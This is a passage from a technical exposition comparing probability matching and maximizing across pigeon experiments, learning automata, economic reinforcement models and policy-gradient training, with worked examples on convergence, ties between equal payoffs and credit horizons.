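Prelec answers that leisure may explain how much a pigeon pecks in total, but not how it divides its pecks. If a peck takes the same time and effort on either key, shifting a peck from the interval key to the ratio key brings more food without changing leisure. In a reply to critics, Prelec (1983) adds that the maximizing theory has this problem even if the value of food and leisure isn't a simple sum. The argument is weaker if pecks take longer on one key than on the other, a possible objection Prelec acknowledges.

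In *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules* (1983), Green, Rachlin and Hanson tested the leisure explanation by making rewards at the interval-like key depend on responses instead of elapsed time, so resting no longer brought food closer. Their pigeons then favored the ratio key, as maximizing predicts. This is good evidence that leisure can matter, but the result seems unusual. In a 1992 comparison of similar experiments, theirs was the only one with a significant bias toward the ratio key and undermatching.

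Another reply is that animals do maximize, but only one choice ahead. Molecular maximizing means always choosing the option most likely to produce a reward on the next response. In Prelec's example this leads to strict alternation, because B is more likely than A to produce a reward if it was not chosen on the previous trial, and less likely if it was. In *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, Silberberg and Ziriax (1985) argue that this rule describes pigeons' choices in Vaughan's experiment. Even if they are right, the animals are not maximizing their total reward. In Prelec's example, alternation yields 3.48 rewards per hundred trials, compared with the 4.55 available.

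Melioration and molecular maximizing both ignore how a choice affects later rewards, and gradient learning that ignores this effect also ends in matching. Animals can do better when they have more information. In an experiment published in 1995, a response could be rewarded only if the animal's recent choices departed from matching by a required amount. Once the researchers added a light that showed when a response could be rewarded, there was no apparent limit to how far they could train animals to depart from matching. Matching therefore seems to depend partly on how hard it is for animals to see the delayed effects of their choices.

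### Learning over several timescales

Undermatching may be a sensible response when payoffs change. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* (Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the choices of two monkeys that moved their eyes to pick between colored targets. Rewards stayed at a target until the monkey chose that target. The relative reward rates changed without warning about every 100 trials, to ratios between 1:1 and 8:1. If the rates had stayed fixed, matching would have been about the best random strategy.

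An animal that estimates reward rates from its last few rewards adapts quickly to a change, but its estimates are noisy. Averaging over thousands of trials makes the estimates steadier, but they then barely reflect the current rates. Iigaya and colleagues propose that the monkeys combined fast and slow averages. Suppose one target currently supplies 75% of the rewards, and both have supplied equal amounts over the long run. With a weight of 0.7 on the fast average and 0.3 on the slow one, the monkey would choose the better target 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50% = 67.5% of the time. This is undermatching, because matching would require 75%, but the monkey's choices also fluctuate less, which can gain it more reward than undermatching loses.

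The monkeys collected a larger share of the available rewards in periods when they undermatched more, although the direct correlation was weak for one of them (p < 0.07, against p < 0.01 for the other). They also tended to favor a color that had yielded more reward in earlier sessions, which is evidence for slow learning. They undermatched more in periods when the influence of past rewards extended further back in time.

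These correlations support the idea that slow learning causes undermatching, but they are weaker evidence that the monkeys had tuned the balance to their environment. The rates changed about equally often throughout, so the best balance should have stayed the same, yet the monkeys' balance drifted over months and varied with the length of recent sessions and the breaks between them. The explanation also doesn't extend easily to the ratio-interval experiments, because Heyman and Herrnstein's pigeons moved toward matching over weeks of unchanged schedules and earned less food as they did so.

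## Which simple learning rules end in matching?

Herrnstein's pigeons faced payoffs that changed with their choices, which gave them a reason to keep using both keys. When payoffs are fixed, as in the light task, a lasting mixture has to come from the way the agent learns. Three of the oldest learning rules give different results. An agent that learns to predict outcomes ends up matching, and one that learns equally from success and failure also ends up with a mixture. An agent that learns only from success tends toward maximizing, though it sometimes settles on the wrong option.

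All three rules adjust p, the probability of choosing the first of two options. After each trial, a rule either leaves p unchanged or moves it a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 or 0. To see where a rule leads, we average the change in p over everything that can happen on a trial and find the value of p at which that average is zero.

### Learning from what happened

Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, used rules of this kind to model rats in a maze, dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people choosing between two options. Estes and Suppes, in *Foundations of Linear Models*, set out the version that psychologists applied most often to guessing tasks. If the left light comes on, p rises by θ(1 − p), where θ is the learning rate. If the right light comes on, p falls by θp. The agent's own guess makes no difference. If the left light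 comes on with frequency f, the average change is

f × θ(1 − p) − (1 − f) × θp = θ(f − p).

This is zero only at p = f, so the agent matches. The mixture is also stable. Suppose f is 0.7, θ is 0.1, and something pushes p up to 0.85. The average gap between p and 0.7 then shrinks by a tenth on every trial and is below 0.015 after 22 trials.

The value of p keeps fluctuating around 0.7 because every outcome moves it. Its standard deviation, calculated from the variance that Estes and Suppes derive, is about 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.03 at a learning rate of 0.01. At a learning rate of 1, p becomes 0 or 1 after every trial, so the agent chooses whichever option was correct on the last trial, which is the win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

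Norman and Yellott (1966), in *Probability matching*, asked whether other rules also end in matching. They considered rules that treat both sides alike and in which the outcome alone determines how p changes. Some nonlinear rules in this class also match in the long run, but only the linear ones guarantee that a group's average p will stay at f if it starts there, however much the group's members differ.

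The result also depends on what the agent counts as an outcome. Estes and Suppes imagine someone who knows that the more frequent light is the better guess, and so moves p toward whichever light came on more often in the last three trials. Like the short-memory guesser described earlier, this person over-matches, and p settles around 0.78 in the 70/30 task.

The predictive rule can do badly when guesses affect outcomes. Estes and Suppes report an experiment in which the first light came on 66% of the time when people guessed it and every time they guessed the second light, so guessing the second light was always wrong. The rule still predicts that people will guess the second light about 25% of the time, because each wrong guess of the first light counts as evidence for the second. In the last block of trials, people guessed at close to the predicted rates. Guessing at those rates makes people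 right about 49% of the time, while always guessing the first light would make them right 66% of the time.

This is good evidence that people sometimes follow outcomes even when doing so makes them less successful. But following outcomes can't explain all of their behavior, because many people in the longer experiments described earlier became strict maximizers, and the predictive rule can't produce strict maximizing while both lights keep coming on.

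### Prediction loss and reward

Modern predictors learn by gradient descent, adjusting a model in small steps to reduce a loss, or measure of error. Let x be 1 if the left light comes on and 0 if the right one does, and let p be the probability the predictor assigns to left. If the loss is half the squared error, (x − p)²/2, a gradient step with learning rate θ changes p by θ(x − p). This is exactly the predictive rule, which raises p by θ(1 − p) after left and lowers it by θp after right.

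A more common choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. If the predictor adjusts its log-odds, each step changes them by θ(x − p). The probability follows a different path, but the average change in the log-odds is again θ(f − p), so the resting point is still p = f.

If the left light comes on 70% of the time, a 70% forecast for left is correct. An agent with this forecast ends up matching if it uses the forecast as its policy, drawing each guess at random with those probabilities, as language models commonly do when they generate text. If it always guesses left instead, it is maximizing.

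The two goals conflict if the same number is both forecast and policy. Raising p from 0.7 to 1 increases the average reward from 0.58 to 0.70, but also the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.30. Training on squared error would move p back to 0.7, while training on reward would favor keeping it at 1.

### Learning from success and failure

Often an agent learns only whether its own choice succeeded. Engineers studied this problem under the name "learning automata", and *Learning Automata A Survey* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974) reviews the main rules. Under linear reward-penalty, a success moves *p* toward the option the agent chose by a fraction *a* of the remaining distance, and a failure moves *p* toward the other option by the same fraction.

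Let c₁ and c₂ be the failure rates of the two options. Four things can happen on a trial:

| Event | Probability | Change in p |
|---|---|---|
| First option succeeds | p(1 − c₁) | +a(1 − p) |
| First option fails | pc₁ | −ap |
| Second option succeeds | (1 − p)(1 − c₂) | −ap |
| Second option fails | (1 − p)c₂ | +a(1 − p) |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them up gives an average change of

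a[c₂(1 − p) − c₁p],

which is zero at p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂). At that point both options produce the same number of failures.

Suppose the options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, so c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.6. The agent settles on average at p = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In a hundred trials, it chooses the first option 75 times and the second 25 times, and each option fails 15 times. Its average reward is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. Choosing at random would earn 0.60 and maximizing would earn 0.80.

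In the light task, this rule is identical to the predictive rule, because a wrong guess reveals that the other light came on. We therefore can't tell from such an experiment which of the two rules people are using. The rules differ when the options succeed or fail independently. In that case, the reward-penalty mixture isn't probability matching in the psychologists' sense. It isn't proportional to the success rates either, since proportional choice would give 67% for rates of 0.8 and 0.4. With success rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the first option is still twice as good, but the agent would choose it only 53% of the time because both options fail so often.

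This mixture is also stable. In the 0.8 and 0.4 example, with a step size of 0.1, the average gap from 0.75 shrinks by 8% per trial, wherever p started. Continuing to choose both options helps if the payoffs change. If the two options swapped success rates, the agent would drift toward choosing the newly better option 75% of the time.

### Learning from success only

Linear reward-inaction keeps the response to success and drops the response to failure. If the options succeed at rates r₁ and r₂, the average change in p is

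p × r₁ × a(1 − p) − (1 − p) × r₂ × ap = a × p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

The average change is positive whenever the first option is better and the agent still uses both. At p = 0.75, where the reward-penalty agent settled in the example above, the reward-inaction agent's p rises by an average of 0.0075 per trial with a step size of 0.1. The average change is zero only at p = 0 and p = 1.

However, the agent can't leave either of those points, and it may end up at the wrong one. Each success of the worse option multiplies the better option's probability by 1 − a. A run of these successes can shrink that probability so fast that the agent never tries the better option again. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 and an even start, the calculated probability of ending at p = 0 is about 20% at a step size of 0.5 and below 0.2% at a step size of 0.1. Smaller steps can make the mistake as unlikely as one wants,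 but they slow learning, which Narendra and Thathachar describe as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Under REINFORCE, the steps instead shrink as the agent nears certainty, so the neglected option's probability falls slowly enough for the agent to keep returning to it.

If the two options are equally good, the average change in p is zero at every p, as it was for REINFORCE with 50/50 lights. Under reward-inaction, random changes still eventually take p to 0 or 1, because each success moves p by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance and p can stop moving only at those two values. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 ends up always choosing the same option, and it is equally likely to be either one.

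Engineers can prevent this by changing the rule. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* modifies reward-inaction with barriers that keep p away from 0 and 1, so the agent can learn a mixed strategy in a game.

### Why penalties can preserve a mixture

Ünsal, in *Stochastic Learning Automata*, gives a general linear rule with separate step sizes, a for success and b for failure. Reward-penalty has b = a and reward-inaction has b = 0. For the options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, setting the average change to zero gives these resting points when both steps are small:

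| Failure step relative to success step | Choices of the better option | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.67 |

Even a small penalty keeps the agent choosing both options. The better option still fails 20% of the time, and when p is close to 1, each failure lowers p by nearly the full step b, while each success barely raises it.

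*Matching and Maximizing*, by Vroon, van Rooij and Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper, reports a similar effect in simulations of a model of learning in the brain. The original model weakened an action six times as much after a missing reward as it strengthened the action after an unexpected one. This worked when the correct action was always rewarded. When it was rewarded only 75% of the time, the model soon stopped acting and was correct in 1% of trials. Forcing it to act raised this to 66%, close to the 63% expected from matching. When the researchers instead slowed the fall in the weights, the model was correct in 74% of trials, almost the 75% expected from maximizing.

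But learning from failure doesn't have to produce a mixture. Under reward-penalty, a success raises the chosen option's probability by a fraction of its distance from 1, while a failure lowers it by a fraction of its distance from 0. Suppose a failure instead reversed the change a success would make, with b in place of a. A failure of the first option would then lower p by b(1 − p), and a failure of the second would raise it by bp. The average change would be (a + b) × p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂), which favors the better option at every mixture.

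A theorem in Narendra and Thathachar's survey generalizes this. They call a rule absolutely expedient if its expected performance improves on every trial, whatever the payoffs, as long as the agent is still mixing. With two options, a rule has this property only if a failure raises the unchosen option's probability by the same percentage, whichever option was chosen. The mirror-image rule meets this condition, but reward-penalty does not. A mirror-image penalty must shrink when p is near 0 or 1, or it could push a probability below zero. Policy-gradient methods avoid that problem by adjusting log-odds.

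### Reinforcement models in economics

Economists have used the same rules to model how people learn in markets and games. In Cross's model, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each payoff moves p toward the chosen option by the payoff times the remaining distance. This is reward-inaction with a step proportional to the payoff, so the average change in p is p(1 − p) times the difference in average payoffs.

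Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that in a continuous-time limit this kind of learning follows the replicator dynamics. In evolutionary game theory, this equation describes how a type spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With fixed payoffs, it leads from any mixture to the better option. But real learning takes steps of finite size, and Ianni (2011) points out that the Cross model doesn't guarantee that players learn the better action. Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, found many other rules whose performance improves from each period to the next, all related to the replicator dynamics.

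Matching arises when a payoff can discourage the agent from repeating a choice. In *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000), Börgers and Sarin study an agent that compares each payoff with an aspiration level. The agent becomes more likely to repeat a choice if its payoff is above that level and less likely if it is below, and the level moves toward the payoffs the agent receives. Börgers and Sarin find that adjusting the level can help, because it stops the agent from being dissatisfied with even the best option, but it also causes lasting departures from maximizing.

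In a simple version, a success pays 1, a failure pays 0, and each step is proportional to the gap between the payoff and the aspiration level. An aspiration of zero gives reward-inaction, and an aspiration of 0.5 gives reward-penalty. If the options again succeed 80% and 40% of the time and the aspiration slowly follows the average payoff, the agent ends up choosing the better option about 69% of the time. The same running average does not cause this departure from maximizing when REINFORCE uses it as a baseline, because REINFORCE uses the same formula for failures as for successes, with the sign reversed.

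An agent may also match because it learns what the other option would have paid. In Erev and Roth's model, the agent keeps a running total of the payoffs credited to each option and chooses each in proportion to its total. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* (Funai, 2019) gives conditions under which an agent that credits both options on every trial ends up choosing each in proportion to its expected payoff. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the totals after a thousand trials are about 800 and 400, so the agent chooses the better option 67% of the time. If it credited only the option it chose, the better option's total would grow faster both because it pays more and because it is chosen more often, and the probability of choosing it would rise on average after every trial.

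The extra information could help an agent that compared the two totals and picked the option with the larger one. It does harm here because the agent reinforces each option for the reward it gave or would have given, as in the predictive rule. *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* (2013) shows that reinforcement can produce probability matching, and that if learning is slow enough, both the agent's choice frequencies and its choice probabilities match. The paper also proves that when agents can see what reward the other options would have given, no rule in the broad class it calls quasi-linear is optimal in every environment.

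## When does policy-gradient training end in maximizing?

Reward-inaction adjusts an action's probability directly and can get stuck on the wrong option. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE adjust log-odds instead. With fixed payoffs and a separate score for each action, they end in maximizing whenever one option has a higher average payoff than the others, though sometimes only after a very long time. When two options have the same average payoff, ordinary policy-gradient training does nothing to stop their relative probabilities from drifting.

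### The average push

Suppose an agent takes the first of two actions with probability p, and the actions pay r₁ and r₂ on average. Let η be the learning rate. Under the REINFORCE update, a reward R raises the log-odds of the first action by 2η(1 − p)R if the agent took that action, and lowers them by 2ηpR if it took the other. The average change is

p × 2η(1 − p)r₁ − (1 − p) × 2ηpr₂ = 2ηp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

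With payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1, this equals the 0.08 × p(1 − p) from the light task. A baseline b that doesn't depend on the action just taken cancels out, because (r₁ − b) − (r₂ − b) = r₁ − r₂.

The average change is zero only if p is 0, p is 1, or the payoffs are equal, so no mixture is a fixed point when the payoffs differ. The agent never reaches a p of exactly 0 or 1, because those values correspond to infinite log-odds.

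The factor p(1 − p) makes the approach slow. In the light task, an agent that starts at an even split and follows the average push exactly guesses left 90% of the time after about 170 trials, 99% after about 1,350 and 99.9% after about 12,700. Each tenfold cut in the remaining wrong guesses takes roughly ten times as long as the one before. Learning is just as slow near zero, so an agent that starts with a 1% chance of guessing left needs about 1,350 trials to reach an even split. If the gap between the payoffs were a tenth as large, all these times would be ten times longer. A mixture can therefore remain at the end of training just because the run was short or the payoffs were close.

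### Convergence theorems

The simplest theorems assume exact gradients, meaning that every step follows the average push, with no randomness. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the gap between expected reward and its maximum then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and that it can't shrink any faster. Softmax is the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities. The theorem also covers tasks with many successive decisions, provided training has some chance of starting in every possible situation.

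Real training has to estimate the push from sampled actions. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proved the 1/t rate for sampled actions with a constant learning rate, but only if that learning rate is very small (its formula gives about 0.0014 in the light task). *Small steps no more* removed that limit for any number of actions, including the two-action case described earlier. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two actions have the same average payoff.

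The proof relies on the fact that REINFORCE's steps shrink as the policy nears certainty about one action, so the combined probability of the other actions falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the agent never stops trying other actions altogether. The paper then shows that the average update eventually outweighs the accumulated effect of chance.

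*REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* (Robertson, Chu and colleagues) drops the assumption that no two actions tie, proves that the agent tries every action infinitely often, and extends the result to tasks with a fixed number of successive decisions. When several actions tie for best, however, any way of dividing choices among them is optimal, so convergence to an optimal policy doesn't show which division the agent ends up with.

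Language model training often reuses samples that an earlier version of the policy produced. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that such training converges to the best action, with any fixed delay, if the learning rate times the largest average payoff is below 4. The proof assumes unlimited samples at each step, so it doesn't account for random variation in the samples.

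Most of these theorems assume that each action has its own score that can change independently. In a neural network, a change that raises one action's score usually moves others too. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies a simple case, in which each score is a weighted sum of the action's features. It finds that training can fail to reach the best action, depending on which features are used. The theorems are therefore good evidence of which way reward pushes a language model, but they don't guarantee where its training will end.

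### Early commitment to a worse action

A guarantee about the long run can be of little use in a run of ordinary length. Suppose an agent in the light task starts at an even split, and its first guess is on the right and happens to be rewarded. Its probability of guessing left then falls to 47.5% with a learning rate of 0.1, but to about 1 in 22,000 with a learning rate of 10. At the higher rate, one rewarded guess on the left would reverse the preference, but the agent hardly ever guesses left, and its successes on the right make left guesses even rarer. About half of such agents would go a million trials without a rewarded guess on the left.

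Simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same problem. The task had four actions with average payoffs of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and the researchers ran it ten times at each learning rate, for a million steps per run. At learning rates of 1 and 10, every run reached the best action. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three were.

In *Does stochastic gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues study how much reward is lost to such delays. For two actions, they find a sharp learning-rate threshold that scales with the gap between the payoffs. The total reward lost grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials when the learning rate is below this threshold, but can grow much faster in some tasks when it is above. This makes sense because the average push is proportional to the learning rate times the gap, while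 the variance of the random steps is proportional to the learning rate squared, so luck dominates when the learning rate is large compared with the gap.

With more than two actions, an agent can commit early to a worse action even when chance plays no part. Mei and colleagues used exact gradients, which involve no random sampling, on a task with three actions and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% for these actions was close to the best policy within 100 steps. An agent that started with 1%, 5% and 94% moved toward the second action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

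This happens because the average update to an action's score is its probability times the difference between its payoff and the agent's average reward. From the second starting point, the average reward is 0.149, so the update is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376 for the second-best. Both payoffs are well above the average, but the second-best action's score grows more than four times as fast because the agent chooses that action more often. By the time the agent has almost stopped choosing the poor action, it chooses the second-best almost every time, and only the small gap between the top two payoffs moves it toward the best action. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proves that these delays can grow in inverse proportion to the best action's starting probability.

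Some faster algorithms can commit permanently to one action. Natural policy gradient is a variant whose steps don't shrink as the agent nears certainty. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes how it reaches the best action when gradients are exact. With sampled actions and no baseline, it has a real chance of taking one action forever, even a worse one. Suppose an agent with two actions has a 99% probability of choosing the one whose reward is always 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each reward raises that action's log-odds by 0.002 under REINFORCE, but by about 0.1 under natural policy gradient. Under natural policy gradient, the other action's probability therefore shrinks by about a tenth with each reward, and the agent has roughly a 90% chance of never trying it again.

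A baseline can prevent this. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proved that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy at a 1/t rate if it subtracts the policy's expected reward from each reward. When an agent nearly always takes one action, this baseline is close to that action's payoff, so further rewards from the action change the policy little.

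REINFORCE doesn't need a baseline to converge, and people usually add one to make the random steps smaller. But a baseline doesn't always help. In a ten-action simulation in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, the best action started with a probability of 2% or 3%, and agents that subtracted their average past reward did worse than agents with no baseline. The paper's explanation is that the baseline reduced the credit the best action got when the agent tried it. But the baseline also reduced how much the best action lost when the agent took other actions, and these effects cancel on average. Perhaps the larger random steps helped some agents escape the poor start sooner.

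### When two options pay the same

Equal payoffs matter most for designs meant to make an agent randomize, because unequal payoffs rule out a lasting mixture. When payoffs are equal, the average update is zero at every p, so any change in p comes from noise.

If both actions always give a reward of 1 and the baseline is also 1, every reward minus the baseline is zero and the policy never changes. An agent that starts at 50/50 stays there, and so does one that starts at 90/10. If something else in training shifted an agent from 50/50 to 90/10, this reward would not shift it back.

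Without the baseline, the policy wanders as it did with the 50/50 lights, even though the rewards are identical. At an even split, with a learning rate of 0.1, an update moves the log-odds up or down by 0.1, depending on which action the agent takes. Random rewards have a similar effect, which a baseline reduces but does not remove. The table gives the average number of trials an agent takes to go from an even split to a given lopsided split in either direction. The calculation treats the small steps as continuous random motion.

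| Reward for either action | Baseline | Trials to reach 90/10 | Trials to reach 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | None | 600 | 5,900 |
| 1 half the time, otherwise 0 | None | 1,200 | 11,800 |
| 1 half the time, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 2,400 | 23,600 |
| Always 1 | 1 | Never | Never |

Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 makes these times a hundred times longer, but makes learning about a real difference in payoffs only ten times slower. A low learning rate can therefore preserve a mixture of options with equal payoffs through a long training run, but it doesn't make the mixture stable.

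The long-run result of a tie depends on whether the rule adjusts probabilities or log-odds. Reward-inaction adjusts the probability p, so it ends in a pure choice, as described earlier. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and under REINFORCE without a baseline they keep wandering and eventually pass every value in both directions, much as a running total of coin flips does.

The agent nevertheless spends most of its time with a policy that strongly favors one action. Suppose both actions always pay 1, and the agent has drifted to choosing one of them 99% of the time. In a typical hundred trials, it takes the common action 99 times, raising the log-odds by about 0.002 each time, and the rare action once, lowering them by about 0.198. These changes cancel, so on average the agent doesn't move back toward even odds, and the individual steps are too small or too rare to take it there quickly.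 Late in training, the policy is probably almost deterministic, though much later it might favor the other action just as strongly.

Even a small difference in reward also breaks a tie. If one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.99, the average push moves the policy from an even split to 90/10 in about 6,600 trials at a learning rate of 0.1, and to 99/1 in about 54,000. No baseline can prevent this, because baselines don't affect the average push. A designer who relies on a tie would therefore have to remove even small differences in cost or convenience between the options.

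### Two correct answers and a wrong one

Ties behave differently when the agent also has a worse option. Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways. Answers A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while answer C is wrong and earns 0. The model gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so its average reward is 0.6.

The push on each score is again the answer's probability times its payoff minus the average reward:

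- A: 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.16
- B: 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.08
- C: 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24

The log-odds of A against B rise by 0.08 (0.16 − 0.08) times the learning rate, even though the two answers are equally good. Both gain because they are better than average, but A gains twice as much because the model gives it twice as often. In general, the log-odds rise by the learning rate times the difference between the two answers' probabilities times the probability of a wrong answer, so they keep rising as long as the model makes errors. The next table shows the results of following the exact gradient at a learning rate of 0.1.

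| Steps | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 70 | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| 620 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 5,400 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |

At first B gains slightly, because it takes some of C's lost probability. Then A gains at B's expense. Errors become rare so slowly that their total effect has no limit, and B's probability eventually goes to zero. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* calls this process "self-reinforcing" and gives a general version of the argument for exact gradients. The exact gradient would keep A and B level if they started exactly level, but any small lead would grow. An even split between correct answers is therefore unstable while errors remain, which is worse for a designer than a mixture that wanders.

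When training uses sampled answers, the initially more common answer has an advantage but doesn't always win. At the starting probabilities, the average step in the log-odds of A against B is 0.008, while the random part of a typical step is about 0.07. An early run of B answers could put B ahead, and B would then have the advantage.

A slightly better answer can lose in this way too. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies two good actions with almost equal payoffs alongside many bad ones. As the agent abandons the bad actions, any chance lead between the good ones grows, until one of them, effectively picked at random, has a probability near 1. If it's the slightly worse one, the agent can stay with it for a very long time. Lattimore shows that avoiding large losses on tasks like this can require a learning rate on the order of the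 payoff gap squared, which is a few millionths for the gap of 0.002 in the paper's simulations. The proof requires more than a handful of bad actions, and Lattimore doubts that losses this severe occur with only three actions, good and bad combined.

Once a model stops making errors, training no longer systematically pushes it toward the more common answer, but the diversity of its answers can still fall. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model that finds routes through a network of points and earns a reward of 1 for any correct route. The paper proves that once the model makes no more errors, its expected distance from an even spread over the valid next steps never decreases. In the paper's experiment, a small transformer kept losing variety after reaching perfect training accuracy, until it gave only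 one route for each pair of points.

A policy can move away from an equal split between two valid steps even when updates favor neither step on average. Starting from an equal split, an update may make either step more likely, so the average log-odds don't change, but the policy becomes less balanced in both cases.

The theorem applies to training with no KL penalty and no baseline, and the result depends on having no baseline. Subtracting a baseline of 1 would give correct routes a reward of 0 and wrong ones −1. A model that always found a correct route would then stop changing and keep whatever variety it still had.

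## When does policy-gradient training end in matching?

With fixed payoffs, policy-gradient training pushes an agent toward the best option, but it can end in matching when the agent's choices affect its later payoffs, as they did for Herrnstein's pigeons. *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum* (Seung, 2004) showed that the result depends on the credit horizon, which is how far back a learning rule links a reward to earlier choices. REINFORCE ends in matching if it credits each reward only to the choice just made, and approaches maximizing if it also credits a long run of earlier choices.

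### A task where the previous choice matters

Sakai and Fukai give an example in which the chance of a reward depends on the agent's current choice and the one before it.

| Previous choice | Chance of reward for option 1 | Chance of reward for option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the agent can't see its previous choice, so it takes option 1 with the same probability p on every trial. Its previous choice was then also option 1 with probability p, so option 1 pays 1 − p on average, and option 2 pays 0.2p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 − 0.2p. Both payoffs are 0.25 at p = 0.75, so that is the matching mixture.

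The agent's average reward is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(0.4 − 0.2p) = 0.4 + 0.4p − 0.8p²,

which is highest at p = 0.25, where the agent earns 0.45. Matching earns little more than half of that, and less than the 0.40 from always choosing option 2. Strict alternation earns (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60, but the agent can only alternate if it knows what it chose last.

### From matching to maximizing

Seung's version of REINFORCE adjusts the log-odds of option 1 directly. After each choice, the agent records an eligibility, which is 1 − p if it chose option 1 and −p if it chose option 2. The agent adds up its recent eligibilities to get an eligibility trace, then changes the log-odds by the learning rate times the reward times this trace.

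If the trace covers only the current choice, the average change in the log-odds is the learning rate times

p(1 − p)[(1 − p) − (0.4 − 0.2p)] = p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.8p).

As with fixed payoffs, the push is proportional to the difference between the two options' average payoffs, but that difference now depends on p. The push is zero at p = 0.75, positive below it and negative above it, so the matching mixture is stable. At a learning rate of 0.1, the average gap between p and 0.75 after a small disturbance halves in about 250 trials.

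Suppose the trace also covers the previous choice. The agent's average reward is 0.2(1 − p) on trials after option 1 and 0.4 + 0.6p on trials after option 2. Crediting the previous choice therefore adds p(1 − p)(−0.2 − 0.8p) to the push, for a total of p(1 − p)(0.4 − 1.6p). The total is zero at p = 0.25, the best mixture available without memory. Extending the trace further would not change this, because in this task no choice affects rewards more than one trial later.

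Seung left open what happens at intermediate horizons when the effects of a choice last longer. We can work this out for Prelec's example, in which option A gives rewards at a fixed rate and rewards at option B remain available until the agent collects them. The table shows where an agent that chooses at random would end up if it learned in small steps.

| Earlier choices credited | Share of choices on B | Rewards per 100 trials |
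|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 31% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 21% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 15% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 12% | 4.4 |
| No limit | 10% | 4.4 |

Crediting one earlier choice moves the agent almost halfway from matching to maximizing. The agent still mixes its choices at every horizon, because visiting B occasionally earns more than never visiting it. A short horizon is therefore necessary for matching in this task, but not for a stable mixture.

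### The price of a longer horizon

A longer trace makes learning noisier because it credits each reward to many choices that didn't affect it. If the trace covers 100 choices instead of one, the random part of a typical update is roughly ten times as large.

In *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter and Bartlett (2011) analyze a trace that fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed number of choices. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, multiplies the credit for each step back in time, which gives a horizon of about 1/(1 − β) choices. The estimated gradient is close to the true one if this horizon exceeds the task's mixing time, which is roughly how long the effects of past events last. But the variance of the estimate grows as β approaches 1. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2025) gives the variance as proportional to 1/[T(1 − β)], where T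 is the number of steps used for the estimate. An estimate with β = 0.99 therefore needs ten times as many steps as one with β = 0.9 to reach the same precision.

Seung suggests that animals might benefit from accepting this bias, because a short horizon lets them learn faster and adapt better when rewards change. The loss can also be small. *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008) separately studied actor-critic learning, a common policy-gradient method, and found that matching earned about as much reward as the best policy in many practical situations.

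A more severe version of this problem arises when language models are trained on long tasks that give a reward only at the end. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) analyzes several synthetic tasks of this kind and finds that the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, because successes become exponentially rare. This cause differs from the noise in a long trace, but it gives developers a similar reason to reward intermediate steps.

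### The missing part of the gradient

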